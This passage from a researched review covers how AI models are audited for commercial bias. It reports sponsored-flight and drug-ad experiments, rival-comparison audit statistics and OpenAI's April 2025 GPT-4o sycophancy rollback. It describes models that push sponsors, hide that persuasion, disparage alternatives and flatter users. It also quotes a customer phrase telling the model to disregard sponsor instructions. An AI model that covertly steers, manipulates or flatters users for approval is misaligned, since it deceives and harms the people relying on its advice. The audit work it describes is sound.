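- The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, where the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt appeared, and it counted this as disclosure to the customer. The concealment rate came out at 3%, when the researchers had expected about 96% from the original paper.

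None of these faults produced an error message, so a tester who stopped at the first result would have concluded that models almost never favour sponsors.

Even after the repairs, the results depended heavily on which model judged the answers. On the same 1,000 answers from the open-weight models, GPT-4o counted 47% as recommending the sponsor, an open-weight judge 65%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini 71%. Anyone who uses such a percentage to accuse a company should also publish the answers so that others can rescore them.

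Maier and colleagues then tested whether a customer could undo the operator's instruction. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored rate, ten open-weight models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
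| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The table itself may have contributed very little, although the paper's title credits it. The last request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction brought the rate down to 2.4% without any table. A test of the table's own effect would have requested a table and left the choice open. Customers can still benefit from stating a criterion, because the model then usually recommends something that meets it.

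Two of the numerical comparisons with the original study are invalid. In one, Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared this with a rate of 71% derived from Wu and colleagues, and suggested that OpenAI had changed the model in between. Providers do change models under the same name, but this comparison isn't evidence that OpenAI did. Maier and colleagues got 71% by treating the original α for GPT-4o as log-odds, but Wu and colleagues had reported it as a probability of 77% with reasoning and 100% without. Those probabilities also come from the follow-up experiment with stated funds and commissions, whereas the 45% comes from the basic experiment.

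The same confusion affects the apparent match for GPT-3.5. The replication's α of 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.81), or 69%. That is 17 points below the original value, which is a probability of 86%. The two teams also fitted somewhat different formulas.

The pattern behind those numbers did replicate. GPT-3.5's sponsored rate rose by about 80 points when the customer's funds increased from $500 to $200,000, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by five points or less. Much of the first effect occurs because a customer with $500 cannot buy a $1,200 ticket. The rate rose by only about 20 points as funds increased from $5,000 to $200,000.

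The replication's most alarming result is that the open-weight models mentioned payday loans in 958 of 1,000 answers to people in financial trouble. That count came from a keyword search, which would also have included answers that warned against payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 answers and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 are too few to establish that, because the true rate could be nearly 10% even if none of them had been miscounted.

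### A drug advertisement before the question

An advertisement in the input is a weaker cue than an instruction. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested this cue in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the team gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a real drug advertisement immediately before the case, and analysed 258,559 answers. The ad was clearly labelled, and the rest of the input stayed the same. Models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the ad and in 47.6% with it.

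Unlike the flight experiments, this study measured what the models did without any cue. It can therefore be used to calculate the difference that Qiu and Mei define as influence, which was about 12.6 percentage points. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026) gives the results by provider. The effect exceeded 20 points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's. The three most advanced Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) showed no clear effect.

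Google's Gemini 3 Pro was among the models least likely to follow the airline website's instructions, yet Google's models were the most affected by drug ads. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies tested different versions on very different tasks, but they are another reason not to rank companies on one experiment.

Some cases were far more extreme than the average. In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% of answers to 100%. Jeannot mentions dapagliflozin for heart failure, where this happened with two models. But the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. They mainly shifted choices among acceptable treatments, so a doctor checking a single answer would find nothing wrong.

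A model may be right to use some of what an ad says. The ad described the product, and a model that knew little about two similar drugs might treat that description as information. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% for the other answers. This gap suggests influence, but part of it would exist anyway, because anyone who recommends a drug tends to give the reasons in its favour. Placing the same facts before the case as neutral text would show how much of the effect came from the information and how much from the promotion.

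Only 29.9% of free-text answers mentioned the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study also describes an arrangement that OpenAI says ChatGPT does not use.

### Whether people and software notice

Auditors could start from users' complaints if users could tell when a model was promoting something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books and marked them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five models. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

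| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

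The two conditions in the paper's main comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, differ in both interface and instruction. The two chat conditions without labels or concealment differ only in the instruction, and the gap between them is 34.4 percentage points. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

The accuracy figures count everyone who reported no bias as zero, so they combine how many people noticed bias with how well those people identified the promoted books. When the model tried to persuade people openly, 22.3% noticed bias, and they were usually right about which books it had promoted. When the model concealed its persuasion, 14.6% noticed. The published figures imply that about 10% also reported bias when the model described the books neutrally. One user's suspicion is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a concealed campaign would produce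 only slightly more complaints than an assistant that described every book neutrally.

The models' bias showed much more clearly in their wording than in their users' reactions. When told to persuade, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives, which they often described with warnings or faint praise. Salvi and colleagues found that disparagement of the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book. With neutral descriptions, the difference in wording was close to zero. An auditor who collects many answers can measure such a difference without relying on users to notice it, but needs to know which products to compare.

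A text classifier trained to recognise advertising in a single answer might remove that need. Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, trained small language models on chatbot answers into which they had inserted ads. More than 90% of the answers that the best models flagged contained ads (precision), and these models found more than 90% of the ads (recall). The general-purpose chat models tested did much worse. In 2025, the research competition Touché set teams two tasks, blending ads into answers and detecting them.

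High scores on such data show that a classifier recognises the kind of ad it has seen in training, but a company could word its ads differently. A more basic problem is that commercial training can change how often a model recommends a product without inserting an ad into any answer. If a model recommends airline A in 60% of answers when 50% would be fair, most of those recommendations are ones a fair model would also have given. The bias shows only in the frequency, which a classifier that reads one answer at a time cannot detect.

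### Yielding to a cue and having a preference

All of these experiments measure how readily a model follows a cue in its input, not whether training has given the model a preference of its own. Three imaginary models illustrate the difference. Each chooses between airlines A and B, which offer equally good flights, and the sponsor is A in half the trials and B in the other half.

| Model | Picks A with no cue | Picks A when A sponsors | Picks B when B sponsors | Average sponsored rate |
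|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, follows sponsorship instructions | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| No preference, ignores sponsorship instructions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained to favour A, ignores sponsorship instructions | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The first model gets by far the worst score, although it favours nobody until an operator tells it to. The third has the kind of commercial bias an outsider would want to find, but it scores the same as the second. Wu and colleagues drew their sponsors at random to cancel out such brand biases. This was the right choice for their question, but it makes the overall score almost useless for detecting those biases. With 23 airlines in the draw, even choosing airline A every time it was offered would change a model's score by little more than four points.

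A high score can therefore come from ordinary instruction-following. Developers train models to do what operators ask, and most shop assistants would also follow a request to "please prioritize" certain airlines. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including the weak response to commission rates. But when Wu and colleagues added that the assistant should act only in the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, frequently in over 90% of trials. The reason is unclear, but the result isn't evidence of a hidden loyalty to particular airlines, because the sponsors changed from trial to trial.

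Researchers could distinguish general obedience from special deference to commercial requests by adding a second instruction with the same wording but no commercial purpose. For example, the model could be told to favour three airlines so that their booking pages can be tested. If it recommended the more expensive flight in 80% of trials when told to favour sponsors and in 78% when told to favour airlines for the page test, it would be showing general obedience. If the second figure were 40%, something in its training would have made it more responsive to commercial requests than to others. A company that planned to sell sponsorship through system prompts would have a reason to train for this. The resulting bias would be in the weights but would appear only when the prompt included a commercial request.

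A low score is not conclusive either. A company could train its model to resist sponsors named by outside operators while still favouring the company's own products. Claude's results in the payday-loan and drug-ad experiments show that some models resist some cues very well, but not what the same models favour when there is no sponsor.

### What a preference without a cue would look like

To test for a preference in the weights, a tester has to remove every cue, which usually means questioning the underlying model directly. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit based on 117 real shopping questions, argues that testers should use the consumer apps instead, because consumers seldom ask for product advice through a developer's interface. The apps are the right place to find out what people are told, but their built-in instructions and searches would obscure a preference in the weights.

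Models can strongly favour particular products without any cue. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), describes a study of about 880,000 drug recommendations by five models. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but on average 97.5% of first choices went to a single one. The models also tended to recommend original brands over cheaper generics, which would raise costs considerably if doctors followed the advice.

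That bias appears much larger than the average effect of an ad in the Mount Sinai study, and it benefits drug companies, but it is poor evidence of commercial training. The five models include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4, whose makers compete with one another and have no evident reason to promote the same original brands. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports that the favoured products had better-known names and more visibility online. Models that learned from similar web pages would favour similar products even if no one at the AI companies intended it.

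A preference for the provider's business partners would be more telling than a preference for famous companies. Suppose a provider has 20 commercial partners. Before running any tests, the tester pairs each partner with a rival that is equally well known and appears about as often on the web. The tester then gives the model the same offers many times, swapping the names between them, and counts how many partners beat their rivals. If the model does not favour partners, about 10 should win. Chance alone would produce 15 or more wins only about 2% of the time, so such a result would be good evidence of a preference in the weights that tracks the provider's interests.

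Finding that a model favours its developer's commercial partners would not prove that the developer intended it. Companies that sign commercial deals with an AI developer may also license their text to it, and a model trained on more text about a partner's products may recommend them more often as a side effect. The tester would also need an accurate list of partners, and companies do not publish all of their agreements.

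## Comparing a suspect model with its competitors

To judge whether a model favours its provider's interests, a tester needs to know how a model without those interests would answer. Other companies' models can stand in for it. If most travel assistants recommend Booking.com in about 20% of answers and one recommends it in 45%, that one deserves a closer look. The tester needs only black-box access and doesn't have to decide what the right answer would have been.

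Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, building on an earlier framework called *Relative Bias* (2025). They use the test to look for "proprietary alignment", their term for shaping a model's behaviour to suit its provider's objectives. Their cases concern censorship, but the method can be adapted to study selling.

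### From answers to a score

The auditor chooses a target model, a comparison set of models from other providers, and a subject area where the target provider's interests might show in the answers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum had GPT-4o list sensitive topics in each area and write questions on each. They asked every model the same questions and scored the answers in two ways.

The first score uses an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a long list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they point in the same direction. On question i, the score of model j is its average distance from the answers of the other K − 1 models:

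δ(i, j) = [sum over k ≠ j of distance(e_ij, e_ik)] / (K − 1)

Here e_ij is the embedding of model j's answer to question i. The model's overall score is the average over all N questions:

D(j) = [δ(1, j) + … + δ(N, j)] / N

Suppose the target is model X, the comparison models are Y and Z, and there are three questions. The distances are invented.

| Question | X to Y | X to Z | Y to Z | Score of X | Score of Y and Z |
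|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Average | | | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The last column leaves X out, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum do when they score the comparison models. Otherwise, an unusual X would make the comparison models look unusual too.

A one-sided Welch's t-test then checks whether the target's average is higher than chance would explain:

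t = (D_target − D_comparison) / √(s²_target/N + s²_comparison/N)

The s² terms are the variances of the scores across questions. In the example, t is 2.1. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 30 questions and the same averages and spread, t would be 6.6 and p would be far below 0.001.

For the second score, a language model acts as judge and rates each answer, for instance from 1 (neutral and factual) to 10 (complete refusal or censorship). The formulas use medians, because the step from 1 to 2 on such a scale need not be as large as the step from 9 to 10:

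d(i) = target's rating on question i − median rating of the comparison models

D_target = median of d(1), …, d(N)

If the judge gives the target 7 and the two comparison models 2 and 3, d is 7 minus the comparison models' average of 2.5, or 4.5. To test the result, Arbabi and Kerschbaum used a bootstrap. They drew a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between the target and the comparison models. They did this 20,000 times to see how often the gap vanished.

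### DeepSeek on China and Meta on Meta

Arbabi and Kerschbaum applied the method to eight models. Journalists had already reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions about China and that Meta's chatbot refused some political questions.

| Target and subject | Questions | Target's distance | Comparison models' distance | p | Gap on the ten-point scale (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
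| DeepSeek-R1 on China | 100 | 0.0561 | 0.0227 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 and 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on the United States | 100 | 0.0296 | 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta AI on Meta | 50 | 0.0520 | 0.0272 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 and 2.5 |

The questions on the United States were a control. They were also politically sensitive, so a model that was just cautious about politics in general should have stood out on them too.

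The most informative comparisons were with copies of the same models. DeepSeek-R1 as hosted by Amazon answered the China questions much like the other seven models (0.0286 against 0.0318). Llama 4, the openly released model behind Meta's chatbot, did not stand out on the questions about Meta either. The unusual behaviour therefore probably came from filters, instructions or extra training that DeepSeek and Meta added to their own services, not from the weights they had released. Comparisons with rivals alone would not have shown this. Most commercial assistants have no openly released copy to compare with.

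A separate experiment tested whether the method could detect a slant that was in the weights. Arbabi and Kerschbaum fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers about China, of which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from DeepSeek's own service and the rest from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both scores rose with the share of DeepSeek answers, and a difference appeared after a single pass through the training data. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy, because a quarter of the training answers were slanted even in the mildest version, and evasiveness about Chinese politics is much easier to spot than a slight lean towards one airline. No version was trained on Claude's answers alone, so the experiment also doesn't show how much of the deviation came from fine-tuning itself.

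The false alarm rate is harder to establish, because nobody knows for certain which commercial models are unaffected. Arbabi and Kerschbaum treated each of the eight models in turn as the target. Of the 22 tests where they suspected nothing, the embedding score flagged two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot on the United States. The judges flagged neither, so Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute those two results to style and recommend the embedding score only as a first screen.

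### Adapting the method to commercial favour

Neither score would work well for product recommendations without changes. Two answers that differ only in the airline they name may have nearly identical embeddings. Using the median is a bigger problem, because a model that promoted its provider's partners on 40 questions out of 100 and matched its rivals on the other 60 would score zero. A better method would be to count how often each model recommends a given brand and compare the averages.

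The questions should resemble what customers ask. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, started with nine types of consumer, such as those on a tight budget or those who care most about convenience. They had GPT-4o adapt each type to a topic and write questions such a person might ask, producing more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer five times, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

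The auditor also needs three groups of brands: the provider's own products, its advertisers' products, and unrelated brands that are about equally well known. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Brands | Target recommends them | Competitors recommend them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own products | 34% | 22% | +12 points |
| Its advertisers' products | 18% | 13% | +5 points |
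| Unrelated brands | 15% | 13% | +2 points |

The last row suggests that the target names well-known brands slightly more often than its competitors do, by 2 points, regardless of who owns the brands. Subtracting those 2 points leaves an excess of 10 points for the provider's own products and 3 for its advertisers' products. The unrelated brands should come from other product categories, because a comparison with direct rivals would count each of the advertiser's gains twice, once as its own gain and again as a rival's loss.

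The choice of competitors matters especially for the second row. A hotel chain that buys ads from one AI company may well buy them from another, and if both companies' models were trained to favour the chain, comparing them would not reveal the effect. The best comparison models come from companies that sell no advertising.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, carried out an audit of this kind for providers' own products. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba all sell cloud services, such as file storage and speech recognition, that a programmer can build into software. The researchers asked 13 models to write code for 20 tasks that several of these companies' services could perform. Ten models came from companies with a stake in one of the services. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, were controls. For each task, the bias is a difference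 between two rates:

bias = share of the model's code that uses its provider's services − average share among the controls

Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its code, while the controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%. The controls averaged 28.2%, so the bias is 18.8 percentage points.

| Model | Provider | Used its provider's services | Bias | Bias with other choices of controls |
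|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 47.0% | +18.8 points | +13.3 to +28.1 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 37.9% | +12.2 points | +5.6 to +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI (counted with Microsoft) | 35.1% | +7.9 points | +6.3 to +9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 23.8% | −4.5 points | −10.0 to +4.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | 11.8% | −13.8 points | −20.4 to −3.6 |

Six of the ten models significantly favoured their own provider. But Google and Amazon each had one model that favoured its own provider and one that disfavoured it, a split that a simple company-wide policy of self-promotion would not produce. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its code, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

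The bias was larger when the models worked as agents, planning and writing ten files for one project. It rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from −4.5 to +16.3. An audit based only on single answers would have missed the bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the increase may come from a model's tendency to stay with the company whose service it used first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it also chose Google for 90% of the service choices in later files that had no technical need for it. In comparable projects where the controls had also started with Google, the figures were 92% for Gemini and 45% for the controls.

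How an auditor defines the provider's interest can also change the result, because grouping a provider with its partner can hide a real preference. GPT-5.4 showed almost no bias (+0.5 points) towards Microsoft and OpenAI together, but that figure combines +3.6 for OpenAI's services with −3.2 for Microsoft's.

### Preferences without a sponsor

Models have strong preferences even where there is no evident commercial interest. *The Invisible Hand*, the earlier study of code-writing models, covered seven models and 30 kinds of task. For speech recognition, 98.6% of the code from DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services, although DeepSeek has no evident reason to promote Google. When users supplied code, the models replaced the service it used in about 2% of cases, without being asked.

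Models probably favour some brands mainly because those brands are more popular in the text they learn from. If 60 of every 100 tutorials on storing files use Amazon's service and 40 use Google's, a well-trained model will give Amazon a probability of about 60%. Developers also set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and a temperature below 1 exaggerates Amazon's lead. At a temperature of 1, the model picks Amazon 60% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are in effect squared and rescaled, so Amazon's share becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At 0, the model picks Amazon every time.

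However, a product's popularity in text can differ from its popularity in the market. *The Invisible Hand* cites a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was over 30% and Azure's only 2%. The researchers suggest that the developers' selection of data and training methods also played a part, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

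Models learn what people say about a brand as well as how often they mention it. Parikh gave two unfinished sentences to the base model of Tulu 3, one of the open pipelines in that study. The model completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. A base model has had no fine-tuning, so both associations came from ordinary text.

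Fame often acts as a tie-breaker. In *Incumbent Advantage*, models always chose the one real brand among ten identical products, but a small difference in quality was usually enough to change the choice. In direct comparisons, an invented brand needed an average rating about 0.075 stars higher to be chosen half the time, and across all conditions the brand name explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings. The strength of this preference differed between companies' models. At the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose it 22% of the time. An auditor comparing those two models on nearly identical offers could mistake Claude's greater reliance on familiar names for favouritism towards a particular famous brand. The control group of unrelated brands should reveal this mistake.

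Fine-tuning can add to a brand's advantage without anyone intending it. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which sells search advertising, studied models that judge whether an ad suits a search. They took 2,000 real ads and changed only the retailer's name. A model they had fine-tuned on 700,000 labelled examples rated the ads second-highest of six when they carried the name of a large retailer, "Retailer A". Retailer A stayed in second place when the researchers randomly removed half of its training examples, but dropped to a tie for third when they removed half of its favourable ones. This suggests that the share of favourable labels mattered more than how often the name appeared.

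### What the comparison can miss

The method cannot detect a bias that every provider shares. The three models in *Incumbent Advantage* came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and comparing any one of them with the other two on identical products would give a bias of zero. Rienecker and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini both markedly favoured American brands and destinations, while DeepSeek was more balanced. Comparing only the two American models would hide much of that preference.

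Competitors' models are not fully independent of one another either. The developers of Tulu 3 used GPT-4o to grade the answers in its preference training. Parikh found that this step moved Tulu's choices about 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14) towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. If a company trained a commercial preference into a model that others use as a grader, the preference could spread to the comparison models and become harder to detect.

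Arbabi and Kerschbaum reply that the method is only meant to find behaviour specific to one provider, which other companies have no reason to copy. This is convincing for Meta's chatbot, since rivals gain nothing by protecting Meta's reputation, but less so for advertising, where several AI companies may sell ads to the same brands. Arbabi and Kerschbaum also concede that comparison models can agree closely with one another because they share a region or training data.

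The choice of comparison models can reverse a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias towards Google was −4.5 points when measured against all three controls but +4.8 against xAI's Grok alone. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that Chinese comparison models might have changed their finding on DeepSeek. They recommend treating each comparison model as the target before the audit and reconsidering any that stand out. This identifies an odd model within a set, but it can't show whether the set as a whole is a fair standard. Catal and colleagues reported the bias for every possible combination of controls, so readers can see which findings depend on the choice of controls.

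The very small p-values give too much confidence here. They measure uncertainty about the questions, and asking more questions reduces that uncertainty but not the uncertainty about the models. With enough questions, any steady difference in style becomes statistically significant, which is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet had p = 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ on the control questions. Even if eight models were interchangeable, a given model would have a one in eight chance of being the most unusual. An auditor who relied on rank alone would need at least 20 models to reduce that chance to 5%. DeepSeek's result on China is persuasive mainly because the gap was so large and disappeared in the copy hosted by Amazon.

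The auditor also has to guess which subjects to test. Arbabi and Kerschbaum present the method as a way to confirm a suspicion, and leave the automatic search for suspicious subjects to future work. Trying many subjects would produce false alarms, about five on average if the auditor tested 100 unaffected product categories at the 5% level. To guard against these, the auditor could use half the questions to find suspicious categories and the other half to test them.

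Finally, a real difference between a model and its competitors does not show what caused it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum give two answers to the objection that models simply differ. A varied comparison set shows how much models ordinarily disagree, and a general difference in style or ability would appear in every subject, whereas DeepSeek stood out on China and not on the United States. The second answer is better, but it does not rule out an innocent cause limited to one subject. If Google trained its models on code examples for its own services, as *The Invisible Hand* suggested it might have, those models could favour Google in cloud computing and nowhere else. Catal and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. An earlier version of the same model would be a closer comparison than any competitor, if the auditor could get one.

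## User approval as a training reward: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that it praised almost anything they put to it, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company had trained the new version partly on users' ratings of its answers. ChatGPT carried no advertisements at the time, and there is no sign that an advertiser or partner had any part in the change. The reward was user approval rather than revenue, but this is the best-documented public case in which a signal close to a commercial one changed a deployed model's general behaviour.

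The fault is known as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, for example by flattering people or agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much attention to "short-term feedback". The programmer Willison called this account "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, was longer and described the training.

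OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its updates to GPT-4o, with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Reinforcement learning has to score new answers that no user has rated, so developers usually train a second model to predict how users would rate them. OpenAI did not describe this step or publish the weight it gave to each reward, but invented figures can show why the weight matters. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into an unpromising café, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one.

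| Answer | Main reward | Predicted approval | Total with approval at 20% | Total with approval at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

When approval makes up 20% of the total reward, training makes candid answers more likely. Above about 29%, it makes flattering ones more likely, although the main reward still scores candid answers higher. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy.

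The company called this an early assessment. It wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Its first account also implies that thumbs ratings already played some part in training, so the change may have been in how OpenAI used them. The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) was more definite. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and reported that teams at OpenAI had traced the fault to overweighting the exchanges users liked.

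That is probably right, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports repeating the training without the new reward, which would be the obvious check. Even that check might be inconclusive, because OpenAI found that each change had looked beneficial by itself and suspected that the combination caused the sycophancy. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions of the model.

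### Why the company's own tests did not stop it

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old one. Users liked the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

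The A/B test was very unlikely to detect this fault because it measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both. A company that trained a model to sell and then judged it by sales would have the same problem.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, a decision OpenAI has called wrong.

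OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful, and HH stood out in the A/B test. OpenAI confirms that it looks at "usage patterns" in such tests. Choosing among finished models by usage optimises for usage, even if no training reward measures it. If return rates follow a bell curve, the highest of five candidates' rates will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with return rates, the candidate with the highest rate will on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. The reward code would contain nothing about return visits, so an auditor would also need the records of why the company released one version and discarded the others.

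### How users found the fault and OpenAI withdrew it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "intelligence and personality". Users began complaining almost immediately. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, someone asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For part of that time, ChatGPT was running the faulty weights with a corrective prompt, so a tester who first tried it on Monday could have found a much milder problem and wrongly concluded that training had little effect.

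The previous version was also a poor baseline. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, GG, to which OpenAI had just returned. Comparing HH with GG would therefore measure only the latest part of a longer shift towards sycophancy. In March, Altman and other executives had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person had, but the public outcry came only after the sudden change in April. People might have taken much longer to object to a gradual change of the same size.

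### Approval, return visits and revenue

Approval can increase revenue because people tend to return to an assistant they like, and frequent users bring in more money. The A/B test of HH is direct evidence for the first claim, since approval and daily return rose together. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic model were more likely to believe they were in the right and to say they would use it again. These results also support the first claim, but stated intention is weaker evidence than actual return.

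User approval does not always serve commercial aims. Flattery that pleases someone for a week may annoy them after a month, and HH embarrassed OpenAI within days. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" instead. This should discourage crude flattery, but it is arguably closer to a commercial target than a thumbs-up, because users who stay satisfied keep paying.

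Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *New York Times* that in early 2023 OpenAI began measuring how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong said that returning users show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October 2025, Turley circulated a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's later pledge about time spent would still allow that goal.

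A target for the whole product doesn't show that engineers included return visits in a training reward. Plaintiffs have nevertheless made that kind of accusation. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), filed on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement". Florida sued in June 2026, arguing that OpenAI gave ChatGPT the manner of a friend to increase engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Eight more states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states present sycophancy as evidence of an attempt to "juice engagement" and build dependency.

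These allegations so far add little evidence about training. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state bases its claims about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and everything else on "information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but has not directly observed. A subpoena could produce more evidence. On 12 June, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Together, these records might show whether the people who set the rewards were also working to meet a retention target.

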